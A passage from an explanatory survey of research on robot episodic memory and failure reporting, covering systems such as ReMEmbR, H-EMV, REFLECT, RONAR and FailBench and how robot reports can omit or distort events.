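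A larger context window (the most text a model can take in at once) would hold more of the robot's history, but no fixed window can hold a history that never stops growing, as Anwar, Welsh and colleagues pointed out in *ReMEmbR* (2024). Longer text also requires disproportionately more computation. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, compares each token with the others, so ten times as much text requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

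Longer inputs also tend to make the answers worse. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate with the longer input, and most invented more answers. For GLM 4.5 Air, the share of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* that four leading models gave up on long searches, or gave uncertain wrong answers, well before their context windows were full.

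Length itself may not be the main cause. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested whether five models could find one fact among filler text. With neutral filler, four of them found it at least 97% of the time, although mostly in inputs of no more than 4,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of statements worded like the fact, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Statements that gave a different value for the same item did the most harm.

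A robot's history is full of similar statements, many of them outdated. If a robot has moved the red cup 40 times in a month, its log has 40 entries with almost the same wording, and only the latest records where the cup is now.

### Looking up single moments

Anwar and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model read only a few selected moments. Their system, ReMEmbR, works in four steps:

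1. While the robot drives, a vision-language model describes every three seconds of video in a caption.
2. Another model converts each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system stores it with the robot's position and the time.
3. When someone asks a question, a language model searches this store by text, by position or by time.
4. The model reads the captions it has retrieved and either answers or searches again, up to three times in all.

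An answer can include coordinates, so someone who asks for the nearest bathroom can have the robot drive there.

The researchers tested ReMEmbR on 210 questions about a wheeled robot's trips around a university campus, each lasting 15 to 30 minutes. For stretches longer than seven minutes, ReMEmbR with GPT-4o answered 65% of the descriptive questions correctly, compared with 55% when GPT-4o read all the captions at once. For stretches of two to seven minutes, GPT-4o did better reading all the captions at once, with 66% correct compared with 58% for ReMEmbR. There were only about 34 descriptive questions for each length, so each gap is about three questions.

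The choice of language model mattered far more. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, ReMEmbR answered 21% of the descriptive questions about long stretches. *RAVEN* (2026) describes a later system that stores an embedding of each image, so it doesn't depend on what a caption mentioned.

Searching memory for individual moments works well for questions such as where the robot saw a sign, but less well when the answer is spread over many moments. A robot that searches this way may answer a question about what it did in the morning with "I picked up a mug" when the useful answer is that it prepared breakfast.

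### The history tree

To answer both kinds of question, Bärmann and colleagues built H-EMV (Hierarchical Episodic Memory Verbalization), which organises the robot's episodic memory as a history tree. Each level of the tree summarises the one below. They revised the system in 2025. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What one node contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **0: raw records** | Everything recorded at one moment, including images, sound, joint angles, position, speech, and the current action and goal | The camera image and arm position at 8:14:05 |
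| **1: scene graphs** | The objects in one raw record and their spatial relations | The cup is in the dishwasher |
| **2: events** | A run of scene graphs, ending when the scene, the action or the goal changes or someone speaks | I put the cup in the dishwasher |
| **3: goals** | The events that served one goal, sometimes with subgoals | I loaded the dishwasher |
| **4 and above: summaries** | A group of neighbouring nodes from the level below | I cleared up after breakfast |

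Up to the third level, the program groups the nodes by fixed rules and mostly describes them with templates. On the real robot, a language model also shortens the long lists of technical details that come with each action.

From the fourth level up, a language model receives the nodes of one level in order, decides which neighbours belong together and writes a summary of each group. These summaries become the nodes of the next level, and the process repeats until only one node remains. If a round leaves the number of nodes unchanged, the program asks the model for a single summary of all of them.

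The program also checks that every node belongs to exactly one group. If the model has left a node out or used it twice, the program sends the list back to the model with an error message. After three failed attempts, it uses a single summary instead. These checks cover only the grouping, so they don't detect a summary that describes its group wrongly.

### Opening and closing branches

Each node has a time span and a summary, and at first the language model sees only those of the top node. It explores the rest by writing short commands in the programming language Python, which the program runs before showing it the result. Suppose the owner asks what colour the cup was that the robot put in the dishwasher last Tuesday. In this invented example, the search goes as follows:

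1. The model opens the top node and sees one summary for each day.
2. It opens Tuesday and searches that branch for a cup and a dishwasher. The search compares meanings and opens only the nodes that match, in this case "I laid the table" and "I loaded the dishwasher".
3. It closes "I laid the table", so that this branch no longer adds to the text it has to read.
4. It opens the dishwasher branch down to the event with the cup. The scene graph lists a cup but no colour.
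5. It passes the camera image from that moment to a vision-language model, which replies that the cup is green.
6. It gives the answer.

The tree's summaries did not include the colour, so the system could supply it only because the image was still available. If the model hasn't finished after a set number of steps, the program makes it answer from whatever is open at that point. That answer may be little better than a guess, and its wording may not show this.

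The model's instructions can also include a worked example. The researchers searched the tree by hand to find answers to 21 questions and saved the commands they used. For each new question, the program includes the saved search for the most similar question.

### Results from two months of housework

For the main test, Bärmann and colleagues combined simulated episodes into histories of up to 100 episodes, with one to five a day, and asked 100 questions at each history length. The table shows the results with full records, which contain the correct objects, actions and goals from the simulator. H-EMV had one worked example, and all three methods used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

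| Episodes | H-EMV, fully correct | H-EMV, at least partly correct | H-EMV, tokens per question | All text at once, fully correct | All text at once, tokens per question | ReMEmbR, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 48% | 74% | 8,500 | 32% | 120,000 | 10% |
| **15** | 48% | 72% | 9,600 | 37% | 372,000 | 6% |
| **25** | 55% | 74% | 23,700 | 35% | 422,000 | 11% |
| **50** | 37% | 68% | 10,200 | 24% | 1,055,000 | 7% |
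| **100** | 34% | 62% | 10,400 | Did not fit | Did not fit | 5% |

The history grew twentyfold while the text that H-EMV processed stayed near 10,000 tokens, except at 25 episodes. That exception could be due to a few questions for which the model opened far too many branches. But accuracy fell as the history grew, and with 100 episodes, two out of three answers were wrong or incomplete.

The upper summaries helped. Without them and without a worked example, the model read 249,000 tokens per question at 100 episodes, compared with 5,600 for the full tree, and gave fewer correct answers at every history length.

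ReMEmbR scored low partly because many of the questions, which were designed to test H-EMV, asked for a summary of an episode or a list of episodes. When Bärmann and colleagues ran H-EMV on the campus questions, which were designed to test ReMEmbR, it answered only 32% of the descriptive ones correctly.

The tree also depends on accurate records at its lowest level. When H-EMV had to recognise objects and actions from camera images alone, 9% to 15% of its answers were fully correct. Its action recogniser was right only 62% of the time, and its errors carried into every level above.

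The 100 episodes span nearly two months but contain only about ten hours of activity. The recordings from the real robot ARMAR-7 also span two months and contain 3.3 hours. On 30 questions about these recordings, H-EMV with GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 43% and at least partly correct answers to 70%. Gemini, given the whole history as text, was also fully correct on 43% but at least partly correct on only 53%. At this length, the tree mainly reduced the number of tokens the model had to process, from 227,000 per question with Gemini to 12,800 with H-EMV. Both tests cover far fewer hours of activity than a robot would accumulate by working full days for two months.

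### Where the search goes wrong

The researchers examined the 20 ARMAR-7 questions that H-EMV with Gemini had answered wrongly or only partly correctly. Retrieval played a part in 19 of them. A failure could have several causes, and in seven cases one of them was the tree. For instance, a summary might contain only the phrase "performed various actions", which gave the model no indication that it should open that branch.

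In one case, someone asked about the last time the robot had grasped the milk, but the model looked at an earlier occasion. An answer based on the wrong occasion can describe a real event correctly, so the listener may have no reason to doubt it.

In the simulated test, Bärmann and colleagues could measure how close each search came, because they knew which period the question was about. They scored every open node by

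*n* = max(0, (*o* − *b*) / (1 − *b*))

Here *o* is the share of the node's time span that falls within the right period, and *b* is the same share for the whole history. If the model opens nothing, *o* equals *b* and the score is 0. For a question about a six-minute episode in a two-month history, the node for the ten-hour day containing the episode scores about 0.01, because the episode fills 1% of that day. The node for the episode itself scores 1. Searches that led to at least partly correct answers scored higher than those that led to wrong answers. For some wrong answers, the model had reached the right branch but not gone deep enough, or had found the right record but misread it.

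Answers from separate searches can also contradict each other. When a later version of the system ran on ARMAR-7, someone asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it said no. When asked why not, it said it had never tried. The person then asked both questions together, and the robot said it had abandoned the trip and had no record of why. The system searched its memory afresh each time, without the previous answer, so it gave two incompatible accounts of the same history.

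### Learning what to forget

H-EMV builds its tree from a complete recording and never shrinks it. In *Learning to Forget* (April 2026), Bärmann and colleagues presented H²-EMV, a new version that builds the tree while the robot works and deletes old branches.

When something new happens, a language model receives the current groups and decides whether the event belongs to one of them or starts another. In one example, the latest group's summary described the robot putting a potato in the microwave and turning it on. When the robot then turned the microwave off, the model rewrote the summary as "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave". A separate rule detects gaps in time so that the model doesn't merge the last job of the evening with the first of the next morning. In several weeks of operation on ARMAR-7, the tree lagged behind events by 47 seconds on average and by 7.2 minutes at most.

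Every node has an expiry date:

τ = *t*ₑₙ𝒹 + Δ*t* · γ

Here *t*ₑₙ𝒹 is the time when the node's events end, and Δ*t* is the standard lifetime for its level, for example 15 minutes for raw records and a day for goals. The factor γ is 1 for levels up to and including goals and doubles with each level above, so summaries last longer than details.

When a node expires, a language model gives it a relevance score α, and the program extends its life by α · Δ*t*. For example, a goal that ended at noon on Monday expires at noon on Tuesday, and a score of 3 would extend its life to noon on Friday. If the score is 0, the program deletes the node's contents and leaves a placeholder, so the robot can at least say it has forgotten. The model can also mark a node to be kept permanently.

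The model bases its scores on a list of plain-language rules drawn from people's complaints. During the weeks on ARMAR-7, a user asked which people the robot had met and learned only that it had met at least one human. The user said it would have been important to know who. Another language model turned the complaint into a rule, and the robot later named the person it had met and gave the place and date.

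Unless a rule covers an event, the robot's default instruction is to forget it. If nobody has told the robot to remember collisions, it may therefore delete the details of one within a day, which saves storage but makes the collision harder to investigate later.

In the tests, each history contained pairs of questions about similar events. The researchers timed the first question to come after the details had expired. They told the system always to remember that kind of event, and asked the second question after a similar event had occurred. The table shows how many answers to the first and second questions were fully correct.

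| Recordings | H²-EMV | Live tree without forgetting | 2024 method without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation, 5 episodes** | 20%, then 34% | 48%, then 28% | 58%, then 44% |
| **Simulation, 25 episodes** | 14%, then 20% | 26%, then 22% | 42%, then 22% |
| **ARMAR-7** | 12%, then 20% | 36%, then 22% | 32%, then 44% |

Forgetting roughly halved first-round accuracy in the simulations and reduced it by more on the real robot's recordings. Learning then recovered part of the loss. On ARMAR-7, accuracy rose from 12% to 20%, or four more correct answers out of 50, while the share of at least partly correct answers doubled from 24% to 48%. Even after the complaint, the system had deleted the details again by the second question in 64% of cases with five episodes and 80% with 25, leaving it only higher-level summaries to answer from.

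The H²-EMV abstract reports 45% less memory and 35% less computation per question. These figures match the results on simulated histories of five episodes, compared with the 2024 method, rather than those on the 20.5 hours of ARMAR-7 recordings mentioned in the same sentence. On the recordings, H²-EMV built a tree 11% smaller than the 2024 method did and used 25% fewer tokens per question. The memory measure counts goals and summaries, but not the images and sensor data below them.

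The ARMAR-7 tree was half the size of a live tree built without forgetting, but each answer took 43% more tokens. Deciding what to forget used another 3.35 million tokens, about as many as answering 240 questions. The robot can do this at night, so forgetting may still make it quicker to reply, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

A simpler method was much more accurate. With 25 simulated episodes, a model that could search a plain list of goals and open its entries, with no summaries above them and no forgetting, answered 71% of the questions correctly. It used 37,000 tokens per question, compared with about 10,000 for H²-EMV. An owner who asks a few questions a day might accept the higher token use. But token use grows with the history, and 25 episodes cover less than three hours of activity.

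### Summaries against plain records

Research on home robots also suggests keeping the original records. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated ten households over 31 days. A robot had to find objects such as mugs and chargers, and could look in up to three rooms each time. From day 14 to day 23, one resident was ill at home and left things in unusual places, but nobody told the robot about the illness.

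The simplest memory used no language model. It listed every room where the robot had seen each object, most recent first. The other four used Qwen3.8-27B. Two of these consisted only of written notes, which the model revised every night. The other two gave the model the full history of sightings, one with notes and one without.

| Memory | Object in the first room searched |
|---|---|
| **Sightings and notes** | 85.6% |
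| **Sightings only** | 85.2% |
| **Last-seen list, no language model** | 82.1% |
| **Notes with conditions attached** | 77.0% |
| **Notes in the style of a playbook** | 76.0% |

In this November 2026 study, the plain list beat both kinds of notes, partly because the program updated the list after every room and the notes only at night. When the researchers updated the list only at night, like the notes, it did no better than the notes with conditions.

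It is fairer to compare notes alone with notes plus sightings. Adding the sightings to the notes with conditions raised the model's score from 75.8% to 84.1% in a repeat run. When the model already had the sightings, removing the notes made no measurable difference.

In a longer run with three households, the same resident fell ill again. Memories that contained sightings did better than during the first illness, while those with only notes did not improve consistently. The notes had recorded where things went but not why. A week after the resident recovered, the three note-writing methods held 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone was ill. In a separate test, the researchers told the model about the illness. It correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs it later removed the illness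 from its notes.

The study measured where a robot looks rather than what it says, but the same gap would affect its reports. A robot with only the notes could not tell its owner which objects had moved because of the illness. The sightings take up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year, so there is little need to delete them.

Images take more space than written notes, but they contain details that the notes leave out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, give the example of a note that there were several mugs on the counter, which doesn't help a robot that must later fetch the orange one. In their 53 simulated tasks, the robot had to store its memories before the request arrived. With their main model, storing camera images led to more successes than storing written descriptions, and took less computation to record because no model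 had to write anything. For every model they tested, the best combination was images with scene graphs.

### One day in an office

*Learning to Live* (2026), by a research team at the robot maker AgiBot, describes a memory that keeps both images and text. An A3 Ultra robot recorded video in an office building from nine in the evening on 21 October 2026 until the same time the next day. The researchers then built the memory from the recording:

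1. A small model went through the video and judged whether something new had happened.
2. The program combined nearby detections and removed those in which little had changed, which left 256 stretches of video.
3. Qwen3.8-27B described each stretch, with times and references to the images.
4. The same model linked the descriptions in half-hour blocks, so that records of one person or object belonged together.

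The finished memory contained 1,296 images, compared with the 86,400 that one image per second would have produced over the full day. Other systems choose what to keep differently. *Worth Remembering* (2026) describes a memory that stores the moments a model identifies as surprising.

The researchers asked six questions three times each and compared the system with a coding agent, a model that writes and runs its own programs. All versions used GPT-6.1-sol to answer.

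| Version | Points out of 30 | Time per answer | Tokens read per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding agent with the video** | 24 | 961.5 seconds | 4.39 million |
| **Coding agent with the video and the memory** | 28.5 | 554.7 seconds | 3.06 million |
| **Robot's own system, with memory and search tools** | 29.5 | 80.6 seconds | 172,800 |

Most of the gain in points came from the memory, partly because it already contained people's names. With only the video, the agent often found the right person but did not compare the face with the photographs on file. The search tools produced most of the reduction in time and text. These figures do not include the resources used to build the memory.

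One user asked who owned two cups left in a meeting room. The system checked images from after the meeting, then footage from before it. One person had brought the green cup and drunk from it. The black cup had been on the table before anyone arrived, so the system named an owner only for the green cup. In one run, the coding agent with the memory assigned both cups to people. The right answer depended on footage from before the meeting, which a summary of the meeting could easily have left out.

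Six questions about one day are a very small test, and the robot did not build the memory or answer questions while it was working. The paper also reports a larger test of 597 questions about simulated histories that the developers had not used in preparing the system. For this test, a coding agent had already written reusable programs for jobs such as listing every time the robot handled an object and putting its visits in order. With these programs, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 37.5% to 65.8% overall, and from 36.2% to 83.3% on questions about time. Ordinary code counts and orders events reliably once it has the right records, whereas a model that reads summaries can easily miss a record.

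### Notes that also steer the robot

The memories described so far are used to answer questions, but some robots also keep notes in plain language to decide what to do next. In *MEM*, published in March 2026, one part of the control model reads the task, the current camera image and its previous notes, then writes the next step, such as "pick up bowl", and updates the notes. Another part turns that step into movements, using the last few seconds of video. This lets the robot clean a kitchen for up to 15 minutes without reprocessing all the earlier images.

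The notes would make an incomplete report because they keep only what the robot still needs for the task. If the robot has put a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl in the cabinet, the notes may include only that it put away three bowls. If it fails twice to pick up a bowl and then succeeds, they include only the success.

This omission helps the robot. A version that listed every instruction so far, including repeated attempts, did much worse. The people who demonstrated the tasks had seldom needed a second attempt, so the model's training data contained hardly any lists with repeats.

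Notes for control can include failures if the developers want them to. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) describes a similar system whose notes can record that a grasp failed, so that the robot opens its gripper and tries again. With notes, the average share of completed stages rose from 30.0% to 40.0% when a simulated robot had to turn on a radio, and from 41.7% to 63.9% when it sorted a package. When a real robot moved a block to a plate, the share rose from 62.5% to 66.3%, or one more success in 20 trials at each of three stages.

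Because the robot's next step depends on its notes, they show what information it was working from, which a summary written afterwards can't. In the radio task, the robot without notes picked up the radio and then put it down without pressing the button. With notes, the robot logged that it had picked up the radio and still had to press the button. If it wrongly logged that it had already pressed the button, it would probably skip that step too. A developer could then find the cause of the mistake in the log, but an owner who read the same note as a report would believe that the radio was on.

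## How does a robot report that something went wrong?

People most need to hear about failures, because someone may have to sweep up a broken cup or finish the job. But some logs, like that of the 2017 kitchen robot, don't include the outcome of an action, so a program that works from them can report a failed attempt as a success.

The cause can also occur several steps before the robot detects a problem. A robot that drops a pot on its way to the stove may drive on and detect the problem only when it tries to put the pot down. It could truthfully report that it failed to put the pot on the stove, but the listener would then look for the pot in the wrong place.

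### Checking each subgoal

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) used GPT-4 in *REFLECT* to find failures and their causes. After a run, their program builds a three-level record.

The bottom level turns each camera image, with its depth measurements, into a scene graph. Fixed rules determine the spatial relations: a cup, for example, counts as inside a sink if more than half of its measured points lie within the sink's outline. The program picks each object's state, such as "turned on", from a list that people wrote in advance. It also picks out the stretches of the sound recording above a certain volume and labels each one, for example as running water or something dropping.

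The middle level describes key events in text. These are moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends. The top level keeps only the observations at the end of each subgoal, such as "put pot in sink".

GPT-4 first takes the top level as input and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the robot achieved each subgoal. At the first "no", the program gives it the middle level up to that moment and prompts it to identify the cause of the failure.

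In one example, a simulated robot had to boil water. The top level showed only that at 0:44 the robot tried to put the pot on the fourth burner with an empty gripper. The middle level had an entry at 0:36 with an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping, so GPT-4 answered that the robot had dropped the pot then, while moving to the stove.

The same entry lists the pot as empty and on a countertop. Two seconds earlier it had been full of water, which had presumably spilled. GPT-4's explanation leaves out both the spill and where the pot ended up.

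If the robot achieved every subgoal, the program assumes that the plan was wrong and has GPT-4 compare it with the final state of the room. In another version of the task, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second. GPT-4 found the mismatch and proposed turning off the second burner and turning on the fourth. Before the robot carries out a correction, the program replaces each step with the most similar action the robot can perform.

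At this stage, GPT-4 is asked what was wrong with the plan "that caused the robot to fail". After a successful run, it would have to look for a fault that doesn't exist. Nobody knows how often it would invent one, because the robot failed in every test run.

### What the explanations depended on

Liu and colleagues staged 100 failures in simulated household tasks. They also steered a real robot arm through 30 failures in a toy kitchen, 16 in carrying out the plan and 14 in the plan itself. The table shows the results for failures in carrying out the plan. People judged whether each explanation was correct and informative.

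| Version | Explained, simulation | Task completed after correction, simulation | Explained, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 88.4% | 79.1% | 68.8% |
| **Top level only** | 76.7% | 51.2% | 56.3% |
| **Free summary by GPT-4 in place of the levels** | 55.8% | 65.1% | 37.5% |
| **One direct question, no subgoal checks** | 46.5% | 60.5% | 43.8% |
| **Full system without sound** | Not tested | Not tested | 50.0% |
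| **Correction without an explanation** | – | 41.9% | – |

For faulty plans, the full system explained 84.2% of the failures in simulation and 78.6% on the real arm. The simulator supplied the correct objects and their states, so the real-arm result better indicates what a robot could do in a home.

On the real arm, the system gave the right time for 15 of the 16 failures in carrying out the plan but explained only 11. Without sound, it explained eight. The difference is only three cases, but it makes sense because a camera on an arm can easily miss an object that falls out of view.

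The free summary did badly because GPT-4 left out details before anyone knew which ones would matter. When a robot failed to take an egg from a fridge, the summary included the empty gripper but left out the cause of the failure, the closed fridge door.

Explanations of what went wrong raised the share of tasks that the robot could then complete from 41.9% to 79.1%. Using the top level alone produced more explanations that satisfied the judges than the free summary did, but fewer successful corrections. An explanation such as "The pot was not in the gripper" may satisfy a judge, but it leaves out the pot's location, which a planner needs.

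To keep the record short, the scene graphs include only objects that appear in the plan and objects close to them. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the stove, the vase will probably not be in any scene graph. The record might contain the sound of something dropping, but GPT-4 would still answer "yes" for every subgoal, because none of them concerns the vase.

### Narrating a run in three modes

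REFLECT explains a failure after the run. RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, narrates while the robot works, so a person can step in. Its developers used a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and GPT-4o. The system works in four steps:

1. Cameras, joints and planner all record at different rates, so the program creates a frame every 0.2 seconds and fills it with the reading from each source that is closest in time.
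2. It selects some of these frames as key events.
3. For each key event, it writes three summaries. One lists nearby objects with their distances and relations. Another describes every joint, both in numbers and in plain words. The last gives the plan, the current step and the outcome of each earlier step.
4. GPT-4o receives the summaries and all its earlier narrations, and writes the next narration in the chosen mode.

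Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a short account without numbers or the names of parts, and debug mode gives everything. In the invented example below, a robot has picked up a mug and lost it on the way to the sink.

| Mode | Narration |
|---|---|
| **Alert** | I may have dropped the mug between the table and the sink. Please check the floor. |
| **Info** | I picked up the mug from the table and set off for the sink. My hand has now closed completely and I can't see the mug, so I have probably dropped it. |
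| **Debug** | Time 0:52. Current state NAVIGATE_TO_SINK, previous state PICK_UP_MUG (success). Both gripper fingers at 0% of opening range, down from 31% at 0:47. Base moving forward at 0.18 m/s. Objects detected: table_0 at 1.4 m, chair_0 at 0.9 m. mug_0 not detected. |

The planner still lists the pick-up as a success, which it was at the time. The drop shows up as a change in the gripper between two key events, which a reader of the debug version has to notice among the other numbers. In alert mode, GPT-4o has to flag this change as worth a warning. If it doesn't, the user hears nothing and can't tell the run from a normal one.

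### Failures that selection misses

GPT-4o can only narrate the frames that the second step selects. The program selects a frame whenever the planner moves to a new state. It also measures how fast the camera image is changing and how much the base, camera and arm are moving. It converts each measurement *v* to

*z* = (*v* − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the average of that measurement for the task and *s* is its standard deviation. The program adds up the positive values of *z* from frame to frame and ignores the negative ones. When the total passes a threshold, it selects the frame and starts again from zero.

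This rule finds bursts of movement, but some failures involve very little movement. If the robot is stuck against a chair with its arm still, every *z* is negative and the total stops rising. The program then selects nothing until the planner changes state, which may happen only when the step times out.

The developers tested several thresholds and counted a failure as captured if the program had selected a frame within 1.5 seconds of it. An average run had 1,018 frames and lasted about 204 seconds. For comparison, the last column below is a calculation of how many failures the same number of frames would capture if the program spaced them evenly through an average run.

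| Threshold | Frames selected | Failures captured | Evenly spaced frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 251 | 74% | 100% |
| **10** | 150 | 71% | 100% |
| **20** | 87 | 66% | 100% |
| **40** | 51 | 64% | 74% |
| **80** | 30 | 62% | 44% |
| **160** | 19 | 62% | 28% |
| **Planner changes only** | 12 | 57% | 18% |

Taking one frame every three seconds requires only 68 frames and puts every moment of the run within 1.5 seconds of a frame. Selection at the lowest threshold uses 251 frames and still misses a quarter of the failures, because it takes most of its frames from the busy parts of the run. Selection is worthwhile only when the program is limited to about 30 frames.

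At the developers' threshold of 80, the movement signals add 18 frames to the planner's 12 but raise the share of captured failures by only five percentage points. Alone, the movement signals capture 19% of failures. Most of the useful information therefore comes from the planner, and a robot without one would lack it.

A failure that no selected frame shows can still be reported if its effects are visible later. If the mug has fallen, it will still be missing at the next key event, and GPT-4o may infer that the robot dropped it along the way. But a robot that bumps a glass door and drives on leaves no such trace, so if no selected frame shows the bump, the narration will omit it in every mode, including debug.

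### Tests on a household robot

The developers recorded 70 runs of four tasks: putting a cup in the sink, heating food in a microwave, hanging up a hat and collecting dirty clothes. They rearranged the rooms to cause failures, and a person took over by remote control when the robot could not continue. The paper reports 76 failures, but its breakdown by type adds up to 73, of which 54 were in handling objects.

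Human experts compared the answers of several systems with explanations that other experts had written. RONAR scored about 11 points higher than REFLECT at both explaining and predicting failures, and about the same at finding when they happened. Both used GPT-4o. But the Stretch had no microphone, so REFLECT had to work without sound. The lack of sound could account for the whole gap, since it had lowered REFLECT's score by 19 points on the real arm in 2023.

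In the explanation test, each system received the key event at which the failure happened, so the scores measure how well a system explains a failure once selection has found it. They exclude failures that selection misses.

RONAR also explained failures better than GPT-4o did when given the raw sensor readings and plan directly, again by 11 points. The microphone made no difference in this comparison, so this result is better evidence that summarising each kind of data first helps.

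Twenty-four people then looked for failures themselves. Each saw four runs of the cup task, one failure per run, and used a different display for each run:

- the robot's video
- the video with plots of all sensor readings
- the video with key frames and the planner's state
- the same, with narration in alert and info mode

Each participant had a different one of the 24 possible pairings of four runs with four displays. They typed the time of the failure, saw the correct time, and then typed why the failure happened.

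The paper's main result is that people were most accurate and fastest with narration. Elsewhere, however, it describes their accuracy as similar with narration and with video alone, so the finding about speed is firmer. The sensor plots did not make people more accurate than video alone.

One failure shows where narration can help. The robot's arm had caught on a chair outside the camera's view, but most participants thought the robot couldn't find the sink. The narration described the arm as slightly extended while the robot turned quickly to the right, and included a warning about a possible obstruction. It did not report a collision, but it pointed people to the arm.

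### When there is no plan to check

Both systems need a list of steps to compare with the results. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and a robot that runs on one may have no such list. One way to find its failures is to show another model a video of the attempt and ask whether the task succeeded.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test of this method. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, many of them by robots running learned control models, and asked 13 models to judge whether each attempt succeeded. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model recognises, on which guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B-it at 0.75.

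A score of 0.77 could still mean mostly false warnings in daily use. Suppose a robot fails at 10 of 100 jobs, and a model judges 77% of both the failures and the successes correctly. The model would flag about eight of the failures but also about 21 of the successes, so nearly three out of four warnings would be false.

The test included REFLECT's 30 real failures. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of them, or 17 when rerun with settings that reduce randomness, and Gemma-4-31B-it recognised 22. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, recognised all 30, but on another set it also misclassified 28 of 30 successes as failures. All five models with this kind of training did worse than the general models they had started from, though the difference was tiny for two of them.

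The models did best when an object's movement showed the outcome. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully in its hole, none scored above 0.60. The models were given only images, although some of the sources had also recorded force or sound. Cropping the images to the area relevant to the outcome raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it wrote before its wrong answers. The reasoning often identified the doubtful point, but the model still chose "success". In one of REFLECT's recordings, the robot drops an apple, which never reaches the bowl. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl, so a report based on its answer would give the owner false information.

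Finding the cause of a failure is harder than detecting it. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on recordings of a two-armed robot. The models were fairly good at recognising that a task had failed but much worse at finding the moment or the step at which it went wrong. On open questions, including the reason for the failure, GPT-4o scored highest, at 40.0%. Training data for such questions are scarce. A robot's logs can often supply the label "success" or "failure" automatically, but an expert has to write each explanation (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*).

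### Looking inside the control model

A video may not contain the cause at all. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, the control model may have misjudged where the bowl was, or it may have closed the gripper too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to tell these apart from the model's internal activity. Their method, MIND, has four steps:

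1. A second network re-expresses the activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at any one time.
2. A program names a feature, for example "gripper near the bowl", if that fact is true almost every time the feature is active. It then tests the name on new runs.
3. During a run, the program tracks which named features are active, for how long and how often they switch on and off. It combines these numbers *z*ⱼ into a score *s* and raises an alarm if the score stays high for several frames.
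4. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns the features that contributed most into a short note.

The contributions are easy to calculate because the score is a weighted sum:

*s* − *s̄* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *z̄*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of the *j*th number, and *s̄* and *z̄*ⱼ are the averages of *s* and *z*ⱼ over successful runs. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot can report in its note that the control model selected the closing action too early.

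In simulation with the control model π0.5, the alarm caught 99% of the failures and gave a false alarm in 3% of the successful runs. The notes were less reliable. With another control model, OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about matters such as the grasp agreed with the record of features, but the language model named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the record lacked the information needed to tell the types apart.

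Ahmed and colleagues also had a real robot put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best version of the alarm caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. Eight of the stove failures had labels to check the note against, and the note named the right failure in three of them.

The most common mistake was to confuse a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had failed to put on the pot. The features for holding the lid sometimes became active briefly while the hand was empty. Even a note that repeats such a record exactly can lead someone to look for a fallen lid when the lid is still on the counter.

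## How can a report be wrong, and how is its accuracy measured?

Suppose a robot tidies a bedroom while its owner is at work. At 10:42, as it lifts a magazine from the bedside table, its forearm knocks over an open medicine bottle, and several tablets roll under the bed. The robot finishes tidying, and that evening the owner asks what it did. The owner needs to know about the tablets because a child or a dog could eat them, but an error at any of six stages can make the report omit or distort the spill.

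| Stage | What goes wrong | What the owner hears |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing** | The arm blocks the camera, and no sensor registers such a light contact. | I tidied the bedside table. |
| **Identification** | The vision model labels the bottle as hand cream. | I tidied the bedside table and knocked over some hand cream. |
| **Selection** | The camera records the fall, but the program selects no frame from that moment. | I tidied the bedside table. |
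| **Summary** | The memory contains the fall, but the summary above it is only "I tidied the bedroom". | I tidied the bedroom. |
| **Retrieval** | The owner asks whether anything fell, and the model searches the wrong day. | No, nothing fell. |
| **Wording** | The language model has no record of what happened next and adds a likely ending. | I knocked over the medicine bottle and put the tablets back. |

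Failures of sensing and selection produce the same sentence here, so the owner can't tell them apart, but they need different repairs. The robot needs a contact sensor on the forearm if there was no signal, or better selection if the program discarded the signal. One failure can also cause another. If the vision model labels the bottle as hand cream, the language model is less likely to include it in a summary, so the misidentification can lead to the bottle's omission from the report.

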